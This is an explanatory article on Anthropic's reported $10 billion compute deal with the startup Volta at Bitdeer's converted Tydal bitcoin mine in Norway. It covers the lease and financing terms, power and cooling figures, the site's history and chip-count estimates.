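# Anthropic's $10 billion compute deal with Volta at Bitdeer's Tydal data center in Norway

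## The deal in outline and the terms needed to follow it

On 4 August 2026 Volta, a cloud startup less than a year old, announced a $10 billion agreement to supply an AI lab with computing capacity from a data center in Norway. Volta did not name the lab, but Bloomberg reported the same day, citing people familiar with the matter, that it is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and that the agreement runs for six years. The data center is in Tydal, in Trøndelag county, where the Singapore company Bitdeer is converting its former bitcoin mine for AI. Also on 4 August, Bitdeer (2026) announced that it had leased the converted halls to Volta for 16 years, for about $4.7 billion.

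According to Bloomberg, Anthropic is buying compute, the processing capacity of specialized chips, which an AI lab needs to train its models and run them for users. Bitdeer owns the site. Volta leases it, puts computers in it and sells the use of them. Dell supplies the computers, which use chips from Nvidia's 2026 generation, Vera Rubin (Vera processors combined with Rubin graphics chips). *Anthropic’s Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway* (Ticong, 2026) describes Volta as coordinating the capital and the service while Bitdeer finishes the campus and Dell helps with installation.

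Volta, not Bitdeer, is responsible for installing the Vera Rubin chips. In August the halls were still under construction, with the first half due on 31 December 2026 and the rest on 31 March 2027. The Decoder's *Anthropic locks in $10 billion of compute from Volta, a cloud startup* mistakenly described Bitdeer as running a site already full of the chips.

### Two contracts, two kinds of business

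Anthropic and Bitdeer have no published contract with each other. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Deal Underpins Bitdeer’s $4.7 Billion Norway AI Lease* points out that the $10 billion compute deal and the $4.7 billion lease are separate agreements, with different parties and different lengths. Volta is the only company that is a party to both.

| | Customer contract | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Volta | Tydal Data Center AS, a Bitdeer subsidiary |
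| Buyer | Anthropic (reported) | Volta Tydal AS, a Volta subsidiary |
| Subject | Compute | Building, power and cooling |
| Length | 6 years (reported) | 16 years; Volta may leave after 10 or add 8 |
| Value | $10 billion | About $4.7 billion, or $8.0 billion with the extension |
| Source | Volta for the value, Bloomberg for the customer and the length | Bitdeer |

The lease is a colocation agreement, in which the landlord rents out space with power and cooling and the tenant brings its own computers. Core Scientific, another mining company that has moved into colocation, had $215.4 million in colocation revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks* (2026). A colocation landlord needs a grid connection, a building and a way to remove heat, but little knowledge of AI.

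Volta is what the industry calls a neocloud, a company that mainly rents out AI chips, unlike the general-purpose clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The best-known neocloud is CoreWeave, which has more than 250,000 graphics chips in 32 data centers, according to The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal*. A neocloud has to buy the chips, keep them running and find customers for them before they go out of date, so it carries most of the risk that comes with the chips.

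Bitdeer is only Volta's landlord at Tydal, but it also runs a small AI cloud of its own. That business brought in $14.0 million of Bitdeer's $228.8 million revenue in the second quarter of 2026 (Bitdeer, 2026). Bitdeer and Volta each describe themselves as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a cloud provider that Nvidia has admitted to its partner program.

### Why megawatts, and why both 121 and 133

Data center landlords charge by electrical power, rather than by floor area as office landlords do, because an AI hall runs out of power first. Practically all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so each extra kilowatt of computing also needs an extra kilowatt of cooling capacity. The power limit remains when a tenant replaces its chips with a newer generation, because the capacity of the grid cable is fixed.

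Power also gives a rough idea of how many machines will fit. Bitdeer said in its results that it expects 21.7 megawatts to support 128 of Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 systems at a building in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, where it is the tenant. Each system is a cabinet of 72 graphics chips from the generation before Vera Rubin. That works out at about 170 kilowatts per cabinet. At the same rate, Tydal could power about 700 cabinets, though Vera Rubin cabinets may not draw the same power, and Volta has not disclosed how many it will install.

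Prices follow the same unit. Core Scientific was billing for 485 megawatts when it earned its $215.4 million, or about $444,000 per megawatt for the quarter. (If some of that capacity came online partway through, the full rate is higher.)

Reports on Tydal give its size sometimes as 121 megawatts and sometimes as 133. Both are right. The 121 are IT megawatts, the power available to the computers themselves. The 133 are gross megawatts, the power that the whole facility draws, including the cooling equipment and the electricity lost on its way through transformers and cables. Engineers express the relation as power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is the facility's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers:

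133 ÷ 121 ≈ 1.10

A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. At 1.1, every ten megawatts of computing needs one more megawatt for cooling and power supply. Bitdeer gives the same figure, "approximately 1.1", in its announcement of the lease. This is a design value for now. Bitdeer calls the 133 figure an estimate, and nobody can measure a hall's PUE until its computers are running.

Bitdeer leads with the smaller number, the IT capacity, because its rent depends on it. Volta's launch used the larger one, as StorageReview's *Volta Comes Out of Stealth With a $10B AI Lab Partnership* reports, and much of the press coverage did too. Wowtale's *Volta Announces $10B AI Infrastructure Deal, Reportedly With Anthropic* (2026) was among the few to explain that 133 megawatts is the electrical capacity of the whole facility. The $10 billion works out to $75 million per gross megawatt but $83 million per IT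 megawatt, so a comparison with another deal can be off by about a tenth if it mixes the two measures.

A third figure, 180 megawatts, is the gross capacity of the full campus once Bitdeer has built two more halls, which it plans for the second half of 2027. Bitdeer's list of sites divides the campus into three phases. Two have 66.5 gross megawatts each and make up Volta's 133, while the third has 47 and is not part of the lease.

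### Where a dollar from Anthropic goes

Spread evenly over six years, $10 billion is about $1.67 billion a year. The lease averages about $294 million a year. If Volta serves the whole customer contract from Tydal, Bitdeer's average rent equals nearly 18 cents of each dollar Anthropic pays. The rent starts below that average and rises by 3% a year, so it should total about $1.5 billion over the first six years, or 15 cents on the dollar.

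Volta also reimburses Bitdeer for electricity, on top of the rent. At full load all year, a facility of 133 gross megawatts uses about 1.17 million megawatt-hours. Bitdeer paid an average of $44 per megawatt-hour across all its sites in the second quarter of 2026. At that price the bill would be about $51 million a year, or another 3 cents. Tydal's own price could well differ, but electricity would have to cost several times as much to approach the rent.

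That leaves roughly 80 cents with Volta, and most of it presumably goes on the computers. Server suppliers normally expect payment around the time of delivery, while Anthropic's payments would arrive over six years. Volta therefore borrows to pay Dell, which has to pay Nvidia for the chips, and repays the lenders with interest out of what Anthropic pays. A dollar that Anthropic pays in 2030 would go largely towards repaying the loan for a server that Dell sold years earlier. Whatever remains covers Volta's staff and other running costs, and any return to its shareholders.

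We don't know how the 80 cents are divided, because the equipment price and the loan terms are not public. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the closest available figure, reporting that the bank began sounding out lenders in late August about $5 billion for Volta's data centers, which may cover more than Tydal. Nvidia sells the chips and is also one of Volta's investors, so some of the money goes back to a company that supplied it.

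All of this assumes that the $10 billion covers Tydal alone, but the companies have not disclosed whether it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* reports that Anthropic's capacity will run only "partly" through Bitdeer, starting in Norway. But Raghuram and Xu (2026), in *Investing in Volta*, and StorageReview's account of the launch both tie the $10 billion to a single 133-megawatt deployment in Norway. Raghuram and Xu work at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Volta, so they have reason to flatter the company but also reason to know what it signed. The $10 billion more likely covers Tydal alone. If part of it pays for computers elsewhere, Bitdeer's rent is a larger share of each dollar earned at Tydal than the 15 to 18 cents above.

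### Letters of credit and project financing

Bitdeer is spending heavily on a building at Tydal for Volta, a tenant with almost no history. Letters of credit are meant to protect Bitdeer if Volta stops paying rent. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a creditor up to a set sum if the bank's customer does not, after which the bank must recover the money from the customer. Bitdeer expects affiliates of JPMorgan and a second institution to arrange letters of credit for about $1.3 billion, or a little over four years of average rent. These were still subject to conditions when Bitdeer announced the lease, and Bitdeer may end the lease if Volta misses certain milestones in arranging them.

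A letter of credit protects Bitdeer, but not the lenders who finance Volta's computers. Loans like theirs are usually made as project financing, which is repaid from one project's income and secured on that project. For example, lenders to a toll bridge are repaid from the tolls. If the tolls fall short, the lenders can take over the bridge, but they usually have no claim on the builder's other property, so they study the traffic forecast more closely than the builder's finances.

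Lenders judge a neocloud's expected income by its customer contracts. Raghuram and Xu explain that debt pays for most data center construction, and that lenders, however much they believe in AI, want a creditworthy customer who has committed for about five years. This is why Anthropic matters so much to the deal even though it builds nothing. As the table shows, Volta's reported income lasts six years, but its rent runs for at least ten. Stanciuc expects any lender to ask about that gap first.

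Raghuram and Xu write as though Volta had already assembled the debt for Tydal by 4 August. Stanciuc reports that JPMorgan had only begun approaching lenders by 27 August, so their account seems premature unless the $5 billion was for other sites.

### How good the evidence is

The lease is well documented. Bitdeer, which is listed on Nasdaq, published the parties, length, value and delivery dates itself. The $4.7 billion value assumes that both sides meet all their obligations for the full 16 years. Bitdeer still listed the lease at the same value and capacity in its third-quarter results on 10 November, according to the highlights in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bitdeer Q3 2026 earnings* (2026).

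The kroner figures don't fully match the dollar figures. Digi.no's *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (2026) reported that Tydal Data Center put the contract at 55 billion kroner, or nearly 76 billion with the extension. If 76 billion kroner is $8.0 billion, a dollar is worth 9.5 kroner, and $4.7 billion would be about 45 billion kroner rather than 55 billion. The dollar amounts are safer to use because they agree with the monthly rent that Bitdeer published alongside them.

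Volta announced the contract's $10 billion value, the Norwegian site and that the customer is an AI lab. Anthropic's name and the six-year length come from Bloomberg's sources, who asked for anonymity because the deal was not public, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic signs USD 10 billion computing deal with Volta Infra*. The figure of $1.67 billion a year is therefore an announced total divided by a length reported by anonymous sources. Bitdeer describes the customer as "a leading AI lab", and Tydal Data Center adds that the lab is American. Both descriptions fit Anthropic, but they would also fit a few other companies. Wowtale adds that The Times also linked Anthropic to the site. When Wowtale wrote, a day after the announcement, neither Volta nor Anthropic had confirmed that Anthropic was the customer.

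## The Tydal bitcoin mine and Bitdeer's turn toward AI, 2018 to 2025

The site that Volta leases was a bitcoin mine until 2026. It is in Ås, in the municipality of Tydal, about 25 kilometers from the Swedish border. According to Evertiq's *I norska Tydal bygger Bitdeer AI-datacenter för 45 miljarder* (2026), the municipality has 770 residents and the site began operating in 2021. Bitdeer mined there as a tenant before it bought the site in April 2024.

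### How a mine turns electricity into income

Computers around the world, rather than a bank or company, keep Bitcoin's accounts. They compete to add the next batch of transactions, called a block, to a shared ledger. To win, a computer has to find a number that, when combined with the block's data and run through a fixed formula called a hash function, gives a result below a set target. Miners find this number by guessing, using machines that make trillions of guesses a second and can do nothing else. The winner collects newly created bitcoins (3.125 per block since April 2024, half as many as before) and the block's transaction fees.

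About every two weeks the network adjusts the target so that a new block keeps coming roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are guessing. The prize is therefore nearly fixed, at about 450 new bitcoins a day, and a miner can expect a share of it in proportion to its share of the guesses. Leaving out the fees:

daily income ≈ (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × 450 × bitcoin price

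The hash rate is the number of guesses per second. A miner earns less when the bitcoin price falls or when other miners add machines, and it can do little about either. It can control how many guesses it gets from a unit of electricity and how much it pays for that unit, so miners look for cheap power in places like Tydal.

### Why central Norway

A bitcoin mine needs only a modest internet connection and has no users who would notice a delay, so it can go almost anywhere that has power. Tydal is in NO3, the central one of Norway's five electricity price areas, which has plenty of hydropower. Wholesale prices there are usually well below those in southern Norway, because the south has the cables to Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, and the lines between the regions can't carry enough power to even out the difference.

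Electricity prices in the area still vary by season. In Bitdeer's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), its strategy chief Haris Basit said the company's average electricity cost had risen about 5% in a quarter, mainly because of winter prices at the Norwegian sites.

The cool climate makes it easier to remove the machines' heat, but the grid connection probably mattered more. TheEnergyMag's *Bitdeer Acquires Its Bitcoin Mining Landlords in Norway for $30M+* (2024) cites a sales presentation from 2021, when the data center was still under construction, that described a local grid of nearly 500 megawatts fed by hydroelectric plants and wind farms. Few villages of this size have a grid that large. Haakon Bryhni, one of the founders, remarked that Tydal is very central if you are an electron, which became the title of an interview by Viseth (2026), *Hvis du er et elektron, er Tydal veldig sentralt*.

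### The founders and their only customer

Bryhni is a professor at Oslo Metropolitan University, and Simula's *How can a data centre “breathe”?* also lists him as a researcher at its institute SimulaMet. The company-register entry *Tydal Data Center AS* (2024) dates the company to 30 April 2021 and lists Bryhni as chief executive and chairman. He owned half of it and ran it with a co-founder, Lars Naas. The two also had a sister company, Troll Housing AS, which served a mine near Molde, on the coast to the west.

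(Some accounts start the story earlier. Bitdeer's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to American regulators for 2025, says that its Norwegian data centers became operational in December 2019. That date covers Molde and Tydal together, and must refer to Molde.)

Both companies earned all their revenue from Bitdeer, which kept its mining containers on their land and paid them for electricity, construction and daily management. Neither mined bitcoin for itself. In 2023, Tydal Data Center made a profit of 49 million kroner on income of 306 million kroner (about $29 million), a margin of about 16%.

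Bitdeer came out of Bitmain, a large maker of bitcoin mining machines that Jihan Wu helped found. Bitmain had also been opening mines, including one in Washington state in May 2018 and one in Texas in February 2019. In January 2021 it split off its mining operations as Bitdeer and gave the shares to its own shareholders. Bitdeer listed on Nasdaq in April 2023 by merging with a listed shell company. Wu is its chairman and chief executive, and controls a majority of the votes. He was born in China but is now a Singapore citizen, as Bryhni told Viseth.

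### What Bitdeer bought in 2024

Bitdeer bought both Norwegian companies on 15 April 2024. It valued the total price at $32.95 million and gave no separate figure for Tydal. It paid $15 million in cash and owed the sellers another $15 million at 6% interest over five years, secured by the two companies' shares. The rest was Bitdeer stock and options. The sites had a combined capacity of 134 megawatts at the time, including 50 at Tydal, so the price was about $246,000 per megawatt.

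In its accounts for the purchase, Bitdeer valued the land, buildings and equipment at $1.3 million and the rights to electricity capacity at $22.4 million. Bitdeer was mostly buying access to the grid, and it already owned the mining machines. Norwegian grid operators grant the capacity rights, which do not expire as long as the holder uses them, so Bitdeer had a reason to keep drawing the power whatever it later decided to run at Tydal.

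Owning its supplier also saved it the margin that the two companies had charged. Bryhni told Viseth that Norway's wealth tax had forced him to sell. The tax applies every year to a person's net wealth, whether or not the assets have produced any cash, and he said his bill had grown to many times his salary as a professor. He said that if he had not sold, he would now own half of what he called Europe's largest AI data center. This is his own account, and he has reason to regret the sale. The two founders sold both companies for about as much as Bitdeer will collect from Volta in six weeks of average rent, which suggests how little buyers were then paying for the possibility of AI.

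Both founders stayed on. Bitdeer's *Report under the Transparency Act*, which Norwegian law requires, lists Bryhni as chairman of Tydal Data Center and Naas as chairman of Troll Housing in June 2026. It also describes a sister company, Norwegian AI Technology AS, whose business in 2025 was hosting mining machines.

Bitdeer was already adding 175 megawatts to Tydal's original 50 when it bought the site. TheEnergyMag reported that it planned to use immersion cooling, with the machines in a bath of liquid, and to finish by the middle of 2025. At the end of 2024, the first 50 megawatts were online, another 40 were awaiting regulatory approval and 135 were still in progress. Bitdeer's list for October 2025 showed 225 megawatts of electrical capacity. Bitdeer (2026) listed all 225 as online at the end of January 2026 and marked all of it for conversion from mining to AI. Most of the mine was therefore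 at most about a year old when Bitdeer decided to replace it.

### How Norway treated the miners

Norwegian politicians had turned against bitcoin mining before Tydal Data Center existed. Norway taxes electricity use, and from 2016 large data centers paid a reduced rate of about half an øre per kilowatt-hour instead of roughly 15 øre (100 øre make one krone). The 2019 national budget, negotiated in late 2018, was supposed to end this discount for miners, but in October 2022 the government was still proposing to end it, this time from 2023. Trygve Slagsvold Vedum, then finance minister, argued that the power market had changed completely since the discount began and that the community needed the power.

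The two rates differ by about $14 per megawatt-hour. Bitdeer paid an average of $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity across all its sites in 2025. For a miner paying that price, an extra $14 per megawatt-hour would raise the power bill by nearly a third.

In June 2025 the government went further and said it wanted a temporary ban on new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods, a measure it planned to study that autumn. Karianne Tung, the minister for digitalization, said mining used a lot of power but created few jobs and little income for local communities. The proposal was aimed at new centers and did not require Tydal to stop mining. A year later, Bitdeer still listed its Molde site as an operating mine.

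The policy may still have made AI more attractive, since a miner whose tax advantage was expiring and who had no prospect of new sites in Norway would want another use for its grid connection. But Basit's case to investors in February 2026 was financial, and the figures are bad enough to explain the decision even without the policy.

### What a megawatt of mining earned

Bitdeer's reports for the fourth quarter of 2025 contain enough to estimate its mining revenue per megawatt. It took in $168.6 million from mining for its own account. At the end of December its own machines had a hash rate of just over 55 exahashes per second, or 55 million trillion guesses, and its fleet used an average of 17.9 joules per trillion guesses. A joule per second is a watt, so the power needed was:

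55 million × 17.9 ≈ 985 million watts, or 985 megawatts

Dividing the revenue by 985 gives about $171,000 per megawatt for the quarter. This is probably too low, because Bitdeer added machines throughout the quarter and had fewer running on average than at the end. If the average was 45 exahashes, the same calculation gives 806 megawatts and $209,000 per megawatt. The older machines used more power per guess, which lowers the estimate a little. A figure between $170,000 and $210,000 seems reasonable.

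Electricity took a large part of that. A megawatt running for the whole quarter uses 2,208 megawatt-hours, which cost about $102,000 at Bitdeer's average price of $46 per megawatt-hour. That left perhaps $70,000 to $110,000 per megawatt for machines, staff and buildings. The machines are a large expense because Bitdeer now writes them off over three years.

At these average rates, all 225 megawatts at Tydal would bring in $38 million to $47 million a quarter and use about $23 million of electricity. The lease to Volta averages about $73 million a quarter, and Volta pays for the power and supplies the machines, but Bitdeer has to rebuild the halls first.

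Bitdeer's overall gross profit fell from 24.1% of revenue in the third quarter to 4.7% in the fourth. Basit blamed a 13% fall in the average bitcoin price, more competition from other miners, the Norwegian winter and depreciation. Part of the depreciation came from an accounting change, as Bitdeer had written its machines off over five years until that quarter. The bitcoin price was the more serious problem. It fell from a peak of about $126,000 in October 2025 to about $67,000 at the end of March 2026, more than a miner could make up for in six months with better machines.

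### From its own cloud to a tenant's rent

Bitdeer first hoped to sell AI computing itself. In October 2025 it published a best case in which it would devote 200 megawatts to its own AI cloud by the end of 2026 and earn more than $2 billion a year. That is more than $10 million per megawatt, at least ten times what mining brought in, but a cloud provider also has to buy AI chips, which cost far more than mining machines. Bitdeer's AI business had revenue of $6.8 million in 2025, and at the end of March 2026 it had 2,128 graphics chips. The company ended 2025 with $149 million in cash and about $1 billion in borrowings, so it was unlikely to be able to buy enough Nvidia systems to fill 200 megawatts soon.

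By February 2026 Bitdeer had changed its plan. Basit told investors that the company was prioritizing colocation at its large sites in Norway and the United States, where demand had grown substantially in recent months. He said it would not install large numbers of chips before customers had committed to pay for them. He also expected the shortage of AI computing to last well into 2027, and called the time it takes to get power "a critical variable". If he was right, Bitdeer's existing grid connections were worth more than its experience with bitcoin miners or AI chips, and it could profit from them as a landlord without risking money on chips that might lose their value.

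Bitdeer sold the last of its bitcoin in the same month, and reported that it held none as of 20 February. The bitcoin was worth too little to fund the company's move into AI. Bitdeer had carried it at $65 million at the end of 2025, and also had $136 million in cryptocurrency receivables, which included bitcoin pledged against a loan. According to Basit, new AI data centers typically cost $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, though he expected the conversion of Tydal to cost much less. At the typical cost, the two sums together would pay for only 17 to 25 megawatts. Bitdeer raised more in February by issuing $375 million of convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares, though it used part of the money to buy back older notes.

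Bitdeer also remained involved in bitcoin. It borrowed coins from BIT Group, a related company that stores its cryptocurrency, and still owed about 2,802 of them when it filed its annual report.

Mining was still growing elsewhere, too. The annual report gives a planned use for each of Bitdeer's sites as of 31 March 2026, with a total capacity of 1,744 megawatts:

| Planned use | Sites | Megawatts |
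|---|---|---|
| Mining | Gedu and Jigmeling (Bhutan), Oromia (Ethiopia), Massillon (Ohio) | 771 |
| Mining, with AI under study | Rockdale (Texas), Molde (Norway) | 647 |
| Converting from mining to AI | Tydal (Norway), Knoxville (Tennessee), Wenatchee (Washington) | 324 |
| AI | Cyberjaya (Malaysia) | 2 |

Bitdeer was converting less than a fifth of its capacity to AI, most of it at Tydal. Its 500-megawatt Jigmeling site, which it only began bringing online in April 2025, is more than twice the size of the old Tydal mine. The company was also preparing a 101-megawatt site in Alberta, Canada, for mining, with its own gas-fired power plant.

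Basit expected Bitdeer to spend $180 million to $200 million on building mines in 2026, not counting the machines, and told investors that the company's own mining was "not plateauing". By the time of the annual report, Bitdeer had begun removing the machines from Tydal. But its own hash rate had risen from 55 exahashes at the end of December to 70.9 at the end of March.

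## Rebuilding Tydal and other Nordic mines for AI, 2025 to July 2026

In June 2025, Bitdeer (2025) was still deploying new mining machines at Tydal. By spring 2026 it was removing machines. The number removed is not public, but it can be estimated from figures for the whole fleet. At the end of June 2026, Bitdeer owned 243,000 machines with a combined hash rate of 73 exahashes per second, using 15.8 joules per trillion hashes. The average machine therefore drew about 4.7 kilowatts, and 225 megawatts would power about 47,000 of them.

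Mining machines are easy to move because they work independently, so a mining company can unplug them one at a time and restart them at another site. It isn't clear where Tydal's machines went, but Bitdeer's own hash rate still rose slightly in the second quarter.

### The construction contract

On 30 March 2026, Bitdeer (2026) announced that Tydal Data Center had hired Data Center Installations AS (DCI) to design and carry out the conversion. DCI, a Norwegian contractor that works only on data centers and other critical infrastructure, has belonged to the Swedish installation group Sparc since 2025. The plan was for 180 gross megawatts by December 2026, mainly for colocation of Vera Rubin systems. DCI's co-founder Bjørn Arve Olsen called the project a significant milestone for the company, "both financially and operationally".

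Bitdeer did not announce a price for the work. A month earlier, Basit had told investors that Bitdeer pays its contractors a fee instead of forming joint ventures with them, which gives it more control and a larger share of the value. This arrangement also means no partner shares the loss if a project goes badly.

Bitdeer had no tenant yet in February, when it was discussing leases with several companies, and it announced the lease to Volta only in August. Meanwhile, it was giving up roughly $40 million a quarter in mining revenue, based on the estimate for the full mine, and preparing the halls for a specific generation of chips.

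By the end of July, Bitdeer no longer expected to finish the whole campus by December. It expected to finish only the first of the three phases, or 37% of the capacity, in 2026, and the last 47 megawatts in the second half of 2027. Basit had already been more cautious in February, expecting the site to be ready for test chips in late 2026 and the first chips to be in regular use in early 2027.

The AI campus will also be smaller than the mine, at 180 megawatts instead of 225. Bitdeer has not explained the difference, but a likely reason is that an AI data center needs spare electrical capacity. A miner can load every transformer fully and accept that some machines will stop if one fails. Basit said Tydal's independent 100-megawatt transformers provide redundancy, but one can take over for another only if it has free capacity.

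### What the mine had and what it lacked

In the same call Basit said Bitdeer had built Tydal to Tier 3 specifications. The Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, defines Tier 3 as a design that lets operators shut down any part of the power or cooling system for maintenance without stopping the computers. But Basit also said the conversion had to add uninterruptible power supplies, batteries, backup generation and more cooling. Tier 3 requires backup generation, so the mine can't have met the whole standard. He probably meant the buildings and the electrical distribution.

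DCI is to follow Nvidia's reference design, a template that builders adapt to their sites. Nvidia's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes the August 2026 version. Tydal's drawings are not public and may differ from it, especially since DCI started work months earlier. Still, the template shows roughly how much a mine differs from an AI data center.

| | Bitcoin mine | Nvidia's reference design |
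|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Large connection and transformers, 225 MW at Tydal | Much the same, from lines above 100 kilovolts |
| Backup power | Not necessary | Generators, including two spares; uninterruptible supply for the core network and its cooling |
| Cooling | Air, or tanks of liquid | Liquid piped to the chips, plus air cooling for other equipment |
| Power density | Under 5 kW per machine | Up to hundreds of kW per cabinet |
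| Data links | Modest internet connection | Fiber entering by separate routes, and a fast network between the halls |

A mine already has most of what the first row lists, plus land and building shells, and these are usually the slowest things to obtain. HIVE Digital, a Canadian mining company that is converting sites in Sweden, says a conversion typically takes nine months and a new build three years, according to Datacenter Forum. HIVE uses those numbers to promote its own strategy. Bitdeer's first timetable for Tydal also allowed nine months, from the end of March to December, but the July timetable puts the last halls at least 15 months after the contract.

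The items in the other rows require new equipment, which the old layout can make harder to install. In Nvidia's design, the fiber that joins the halls into a single cluster can run for at most 500 meters, so a builder can't put chips in just any empty mining shed. Basit didn't mention fiber among the additions at Tydal, although the site will need far more of it than a mine does.

### Why a mine can stop and an AI cluster can't easily

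A miner can cut the power at any moment without losing work, because each guess at the next block is independent of the last. An outage costs the miner the income its machines would have earned, which for most mines is too little to justify batteries and generators.

In AI training, thousands of chips work on one calculation and constantly exchange results, so if a few stop, the rest soon have to wait. Operators therefore save the model's state at intervals, which is called checkpointing. After a failure, they reload the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since. In Nvidia's example power budget for a 100-megawatt site, failures, restarts and checkpointing use up 10 megawatts. When the chips are answering users instead of training, an outage puts no long calculation at risk, but users notice it at once.

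Nvidia's reference design aims for 99.999% availability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, only for the core network and the cooling that serves it. The cooling plant for the graphics chips has no uninterruptible power supply, so in an outage it relies on the cold water already in the pipes until the generators start. Losing a hall of chips for a while is expensive, but it can be cheaper than protecting all of them with batteries. The share of Tydal's load that the new batteries and generators will cover isn't public.

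An AI cluster also strains the grid more than a mine does, because its chips work and pause together, so its power use can jump or fall abruptly from one second to the next. A mine's power use stays nearly flat. According to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, Vera Rubin racks contain capacitors that absorb some of these swings. The reference design also allows for large batteries at the substation.

According to Simula, Tydal Data Center's chairman, Haakon Bryhni, told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that data centers run at a constant load. That may be a fair description over a day, though the load varies from second to second. Bryhni would like data centers to "breathe" with the grid by drawing on batteries or sending jobs elsewhere when electricity is scarce. Sending jobs elsewhere should work better for answering users, since another data center can take the next question, than for a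 training run spread across the memory of thousands of chips.

### Inside a Vera Rubin rack

The systems planned for Tydal come as cabinets called racks. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 72 Rubin graphics chips and 36 Vera processors. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes one manufacturer's version, which is 60 centimeters wide, 1.2 meters deep and 2.3 meters tall. Its 18 trays each hold four graphics chips and two processors. Nine switches connect the graphics chips so closely that software can treat them as one large chip. Volta is buying from Dell, whose racks may differ in the details.

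Together the 72 graphics chips have 20.7 terabytes of fast memory. Nvidia's datasheet, whose figures are preliminary, lists the total bandwidth of the links between them as 260 terabytes per second, while its product page lists 216. Nvidia also advertises up to ten times as much output per megawatt on one particular language model as its GB200 racks, which are two years older. Even if the real gain is much smaller, a landlord with a fixed power supply has a good reason to prepare for the newest chips.

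Nvidia puts the maximum power of a rack at 227 kilowatts. Engineers size the cables and cooling for this load, called the thermal design power, but a rack will often draw less. At that maximum, one rack needs as much power as about 48 mining machines and takes up less than a square meter of floor.

Air can't carry that much heat away from such a small space, so the racks have no fans in their main trays. Coolant enters at up to 45°C and flows through cold plates, which are hollow metal plates that sit on the chips. It then passes through a heat exchanger called the coolant distribution unit, which transfers the heat to the building's separate water loop. That loop carries the heat to outdoor dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans.

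Nvidia's reference design calls for a flow of at least 1.5 liters a minute per kilowatt, or about 340 liters a minute for a rack at full power. At that rate, the rack would warm the water by roughly 10°C. Outdoor air can cool water to the coolant temperature of 45°C in almost any Norwegian weather. Nvidia expects a site in Ireland to need additional cooling only in the hottest part of the year. Tydal should do at least as well for most of the year, which makes Bitdeer's design PUE of about 1.1 plausible.

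### The reports of immersion cooling

*Bitdeer’s Tydal site to be rebuilt*, a news item from the cryptocurrency exchange BingX, says the new data center will use immersion cooling, in which whole computers sit in a tank of liquid. Nvidia describes its Vera Rubin rack as 100% liquid-cooled, but the coolant runs through pipes and cold plates without touching the electronics. Immersing the rack would mean abandoning the reference design that DCI is supposed to follow.

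Bitdeer's announcement of the DCI contract doesn't mention immersion cooling. The report is probably wrong about the AI halls and may be based on an older plan, since Bitdeer had intended to use immersion for the mine's 175-megawatt expansion. If Bitdeer built the expansion that way, DCI might be able to reuse some of the outdoor coolers and pipes, but not the tanks.

### How many chips could fit

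The simplest estimate gives every rack its maximum power:

121,000 kW ÷ 227 kW ≈ 533 racks

533 × 72 ≈ 38,400 graphics chips

This leaves no power for storage and the central network. In the 250-megawatt example in Nvidia's reference design, those systems and their cooling use about 9% of the load. If Tydal sets aside the same share, it has power for about 485 racks, which hold about 35,000 chips.

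A higher estimate relies on the fact that racks rarely all need their maximum at once. Nvidia sells a combination of software and site design, called MaxLPS, that moves unused power from one rack to another, so that an operator can install more racks on the same supply. For a site with a PUE of 1.1, the same as Tydal's, Nvidia expects 400 graphics chips per megawatt. Applied to the gross capacity, this gives:

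133 MW × 400 ≈ 53,200 graphics chips, or about 739 racks

Each rack would then have an average of about 164 kilowatts of IT power. Nvidia's 250-megawatt example has 1,536 racks, or 163 kilowatts each. The two figures agree, but both come from Nvidia, so they are not independent evidence. Nvidia was still testing Vera Rubin when it published the rate of 400 per megawatt, and it assumed the chips would be answering users. Training usually needs more power per rack. Nvidia's engineers say a site used mostly for training at first may have to start with fewer racks and add more later.

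The reference design lists the thermal design power of a Vera Rubin cabinet as 330 kilowatts. This is more likely a limit for the wiring and cooling of an individual cabinet than what every cabinet would draw at once, so it probably doesn't contradict the figures above. If every cabinet did draw 330 kilowatts, Tydal could run only about 366 racks, but the 1,536 racks in Nvidia's own example would need 507 megawatts, twice what the example site has.

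Tydal's 121 megawatts of IT capacity could therefore power between 35,000 and 53,000 graphics chips. If Anthropic uses them for both training and answering users, 40,000 to 45,000 seems a reasonable guess. CoreWeave has about six times that many across its 32 data centers, though most of its chips are older and slower.

### HIVE in Boden

Other Nordic miners were trying the same thing, mostly on a smaller scale. HIVE has operated in Boden, in northern Sweden, since 2018. It mined Ethereum there at first and bitcoin later. People mined Ethereum, a cryptocurrency, with graphics chips until its network stopped using mining.

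In 2025 HIVE announced that it would turn a basic data center in Boden into a liquid-cooled Tier 3 facility for 2,000 Nvidia chips, with construction to start that quarter. This is probably the 7-megawatt building that TodayOnChain describes. Unlike Bitdeer, HIVE was also in a long dispute with the Swedish tax authorities. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Expands AI Data Centers in Canada* reports that the company was preparing to wind down part of its Swedish mining because of the dispute.

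HIVE's second project in the town is larger but less certain. In June 2026 the municipal council approved HIVE's purchase of a 32-megawatt site that the company had been using for years. A week later HIVE signed a letter of intent with an unnamed Swedish technology company for a lease of up to ten years. The Energy Mag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease* (2026) reports that the site would provide about 25 megawatts for computers and hold up to 10,000 GB300 chips, with a mix of liquid and air cooling.

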